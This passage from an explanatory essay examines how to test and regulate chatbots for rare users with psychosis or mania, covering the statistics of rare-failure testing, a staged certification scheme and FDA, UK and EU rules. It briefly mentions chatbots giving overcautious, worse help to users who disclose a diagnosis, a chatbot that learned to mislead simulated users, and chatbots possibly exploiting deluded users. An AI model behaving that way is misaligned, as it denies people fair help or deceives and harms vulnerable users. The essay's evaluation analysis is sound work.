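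Whatever its cause, that caution doesn't help a user who wants help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, but that test used single messages without a personal disclosure. A developer would need to run the same everyday tasks with and without a disclosed diagnosis to find out whether a safeguard leads to worse help for users who disclose one. The developer could then restrict the use of health information to conversations where it is relevant, as OpenAI says it does with its safety summaries.

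### People who show no signs

A detector that finds 90% of people with signs of psychosis or mania misses 70 people in every million users, or about 84,000 a week at ChatGPT's present size. It also cannot find anyone who hides their symptoms or only asks the chatbot practical questions. People whose illness takes an unusual form are probably the easiest to miss, because developers have few examples of them to build a detector from. An adaptive safeguard can therefore suffer from the same shortage of data as the model it is meant to correct.

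Relatives sometimes notice signs that software cannot detect. Anthropic has procedures for concerns reported by users or third parties, in which staff assess how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. Such reports depend on someone knowing that the person uses a chatbot, and they could be mistaken or malicious.

The chatbot's default behaviour is the only protection for everyone else whom a detector misses. If the chatbot replies cautiously to the cartel message by default, a deluded man benefits even though the software has not detected that he is ill.

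## How should a model be tested before rare users rely on it?

Before releasing a chatbot, developers need to know how its default behaviour affects rare users, but they can learn very little about this from an average score. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a random sample of 1,000 users contains 0.7 such people on average, and about half of such samples contain none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about seven, and a model that failed all seven but served everyone else well would score 99.93%. A tester would have to sample about 1.4 million users at random to find 1,000 people in this group.

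Passing a small number of tests proves little either. If a model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. Unless *n* is very small, the answer is close to

*p* = 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

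| Failure rate to rule out | Ill users to test, with no failures | Random users who would include that many | Ill ChatGPT users affected each week at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 43,000 | 84,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 430,000 | 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4.3 million | 840 |

The last column uses the earlier estimate of 840,000 ChatGPT users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The rule assumes independent tests, and chatbot tests often aren't. Suppose a developer runs 20 scripts 150 times each, for 3,000 conversations. A model that handles a script well once will probably do so again, so the repeats add little. The effective number of tests is roughly

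*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per script and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their results are. If ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 conversations are worth about 97 independent ones, and a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Errors in scoring weaken the result further. If reviewers notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### Finding or creating enough cases

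A company with many users can find rare cases faster with a detector. About 6% of the users flagged by the detector described earlier are real cases, so reviewers would find 1,000 real cases by checking about 17,000 flagged users instead of 1.4 million random ones. But this sample omits everyone the detector missed, and the chatbot may serve those people worst. If the detector finds 90% of the rare users, and the chatbot fails 2% of those and 30% of the rest, the true failure rate is 4.8%, more than twice the 2% that reviewers would measure.

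Once a developer has enough cases, it can report results separately for each group, so that good results for the majority no longer hide bad ones for the minority. This requires knowing who belongs to each group, and each division makes the samples smaller. If the 300 ill people in a test are split evenly among five illnesses, a perfect result for the 60 people with any one illness rules out only failure rates above 5%. Dividing the data too finely also creates false alarms. Among 40 groups that a model serves equally well, about two will look significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

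Deliberately hard test sets reveal faults with fewer examples, but their scores do not give the failure rate in ordinary use, which also depends on how often hard cases occur. The invented figures below illustrate this.

| | Fails on hard cases | Fails on other cases | Overall, if 1% of cases are hard | Overall, if 30% of cases are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6.1% |
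| Model B | 10% | 1% | 1.1% | 3.7% |

Model B looks twice as safe as Model A on the hard test set, but if only 1% of ill users' conversations are that hard, it fails more than three times as often overall. OpenAI reported an 8% failure rate for psychosis and mania for its retrained GPT-5. That figure comes from a hard test set, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but outsiders cannot calculate it.

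A test set can also omit the relevant failure, as standard benchmarks did when a chatbot learned to mislead 2% of its simulated users. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, scores replies partly on awareness of context, and doctors helped to check the scoring. Garcia and colleagues call it a step in the right direction but not a solution to atypicality. They give the example of a model that treats a psychotic episode as ordinary distress about a relationship. This objection applies more to HealthBench's coverage than to benchmarks in general, because a developer could add such cases, although thinking of them in advance is harder.

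Tahseen observes that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe replies, usually lacks psychiatric expertise in distorted thinking. Tahseen proposes that clinicians help design these tests and publish a guide to when a reply should challenge a user's account, along with figures on how often raters agree when they apply it. Tahseen acknowledges that it is not yet known whether this would make chatbots safer. Clinicians' time is also limited. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 conversations, the review would take 1,000 hours of their time.

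Simulated patients remove the shortage of test cases. But even if a model makes no mistakes with them, that puts an upper limit on its failure rate only for patients like the simulated ones, and real patients may talk or react differently.

Monitoring after release covers real users, and a large service can quickly observe many people from a rare group. At ChatGPT's size, 1,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania would appear in about 12 minutes of average traffic. A new app with 10,000 users might have only seven such people in a week, so its developers could take months to notice a problem that ChatGPT's developers could find in an hour. At any size, the company learns of a failure only after someone has received the bad reply, and its logs don't record what the person did next.

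### Approving one use at a time

Garcia and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict every failure, so developers should limit who uses a psychiatric chatbot and widen access in steps. Their scheme, Dynamic Contextual Certification, has four phases. Each approval covers only a particular use in a particular context, including the kind of patient and the supervision.

1. In a pilot, patients with mild depression or anxiety use the chatbot for a low-risk purpose, such as support with cognitive behavioural therapy, under close clinical supervision. Staff log the conversations and collect feedback from patients and clinicians. The aim is to find where the chatbot stops working well as much as to show that it is safe.
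2. Trials extend it to similar patients, for example from people with chronic depression to people who have both depression and anxiety. Trained overseers watch for replies that don't suit the new group. Success with mild anxiety would not justify use in acute panic disorder or psychosis without specific tests.
3. Wider use follows if the chatbot has proved safe and effective in enough different settings. This can include direct sale to the public, but only for the uses and groups already tested. Records must allow investigators to reconstruct what went wrong, much as flight recorders do after a crash.
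4. Monitoring continues indefinitely. A substantial update to the model or a new group of users, such as adolescents with unstable moods, requires fresh evaluation. Regulators or other overseers can withdraw an approval if new evidence of harm emerges, as they can with a drug.

The scheme addresses the problem that a model can work well for one group and badly for another. But Garcia and colleagues set no failure rate or number of patients for moving to the next phase, and the rule of three suggests that the numbers would be large. If every combination of ten conditions, three levels of severity and two kinds of supervision needed separate approval, testing 300 patients for each of the 60 combinations would take 18,000 people. A major update could require repeating much of this work. Garcia and colleagues also don't say how developers should correct a model after a failure when nobody fully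 understands how it works.

A pilot also can't reliably exclude people with psychosis. Someone early in a first episode may seem only anxious and short of sleep, and could join a trial for mild anxiety before being diagnosed. From the first phase, therefore, the chatbot needs to respond safely to delusions, even if its approval doesn't cover psychosis.

### The cost of waiting

Garcia and colleagues consider the objection that few users are atypical, so slow approval might do more harm than good by delaying help. They answer that atypical users are much more common among psychiatric patients than in the general population, and that a rare harm deserves strong precautions if it is severe enough. They add that harming a few people can damage many other people's trust in medicine, which is hard to rebuild.

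The argument about severity also applies to delay, because untreated illness can kill. Garcia and colleagues themselves report that some rural parts of the United States have more than 30,000 patients per psychiatrist. The Therabot trial is evidence that people with depression are worse off if they wait, but it excluded people with psychosis and so provides no such evidence for them.

Approving a model separately for each group can reduce the harm caused by delay. Suppose, using invented figures, that over a year a chatbot prevents a crisis in 3 of every 1,000 people with mild depression and causes one in 1 of every 1,000. Withholding it from 100,000 of these people for a year would then lead to 200 more crises. If the two rates were reversed for people with psychosis, withholding it from 100,000 of them for a year would lead to 200 fewer. A single release date for everyone could therefore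 be wrong for both groups.

The scheme's biggest limitation is that ill people already use general chatbots, which aren't approved for any group of patients and have no clinician in charge. A man turned away from a certified app because he has psychosis may open ChatGPT instead. A fair trial of a psychiatric chatbot would therefore compare it with both a waiting list and the general chatbot its patients would otherwise use.

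Companies could still apply parts of the scheme to general chatbots. If OpenAI gave a new model to 1% of ChatGPT's users first, about 12 million people would receive it each week, including about 8,400 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, more than any clinical trial could recruit. The company could compare the new model's replies to these users with the old model's, and withdraw the new model if it did worse. However, these users would not have agreed to take part in a test, and they would have no clinician to step in.

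### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat illness. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status tracker on an app maker's website, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. None was for a generative AI product for a mental health condition. In July the FDA cleared Motivista, which treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia alongside a clinician's care, but Motivista is not a conversational AI.

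Makers of wellness apps can avoid device regulation by limiting their claims. According to Moen, the FDA's guidance on wellness products, revised in January 2026, covers claims about managing stress but not claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. Mondaq's *FDA seeks guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI considerations* reports that the FDA's outside advisers called for a clearer line between the two categories in November 2025.

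In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October with hundreds of responses from patients, healthcare providers and companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy may be months or years away, and notes that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices.

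The paper proposes to judge risk by how directly the software guides or takes action and by how serious an error would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the evidence that the FDA might request. Manufacturers would start with benchmarks, then confirm the results by methods such as these:

- running the software on past messages from real patients
- "shadow deployment", which usually means generating replies to live cases without anyone acting on them
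- standardised patient interactions
- review by clinicians
- prospective studies, which follow patients from the start

The manufacturer would have to test its finished product, so a company that built a therapy app on GPT could not rely on OpenAI's results alone. The FDA has not decided how many cases a test should include. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It may have to do this for rare groups, since few trials could recruit 3,000 people with psychosis. Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

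In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, and California required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate for people with psychosis.

In the United Kingdom, mental health software is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more than simple tasks such as storing data or showing fixed content, according to *Device characterisation, regulatory qualification and classification* from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Any function that uses AI to process information counts as more than a simple task, so whether a chatbot is likely to be a medical device depends on its purpose.

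The MHRA considers a product's advertising and actual use as well as its maker's stated purpose. For example, if a company describes an app as a wellbeing product on its website but suggests on social media that it reduces the risk of depression, the company must either meet the rules for medical devices or remove the suggestion. If clinical evidence shows that a device is unsuitable for a particular group, its maker must change the stated purpose to reflect this. Garcia and colleagues propose something similar.

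A general chatbot with no medical purpose falls outside these rules, even though the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The MHRA launched the Airlock on 23 November 2026, with the body that advises the health service on treatments, to work out how to evaluate AI mental health products. The Airlock is part of a project that runs until autumn 2028, according to the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology*. The British government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) records, but it has not yet carried them out.

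The European Union's device rules also depend on the maker's intended purpose, and they explicitly include software for predicting disease. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for those devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. Tahseen notes that neither the Act nor the FDA's principles for machine learning addresses whether what patients report about themselves is reliable.

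The AI Act also requires providers of general chatbots to make clear that users are talking to an AI, and developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks. It bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that learned to exploit deluded users might break this ban, but the ban doesn't require developers to test for this.
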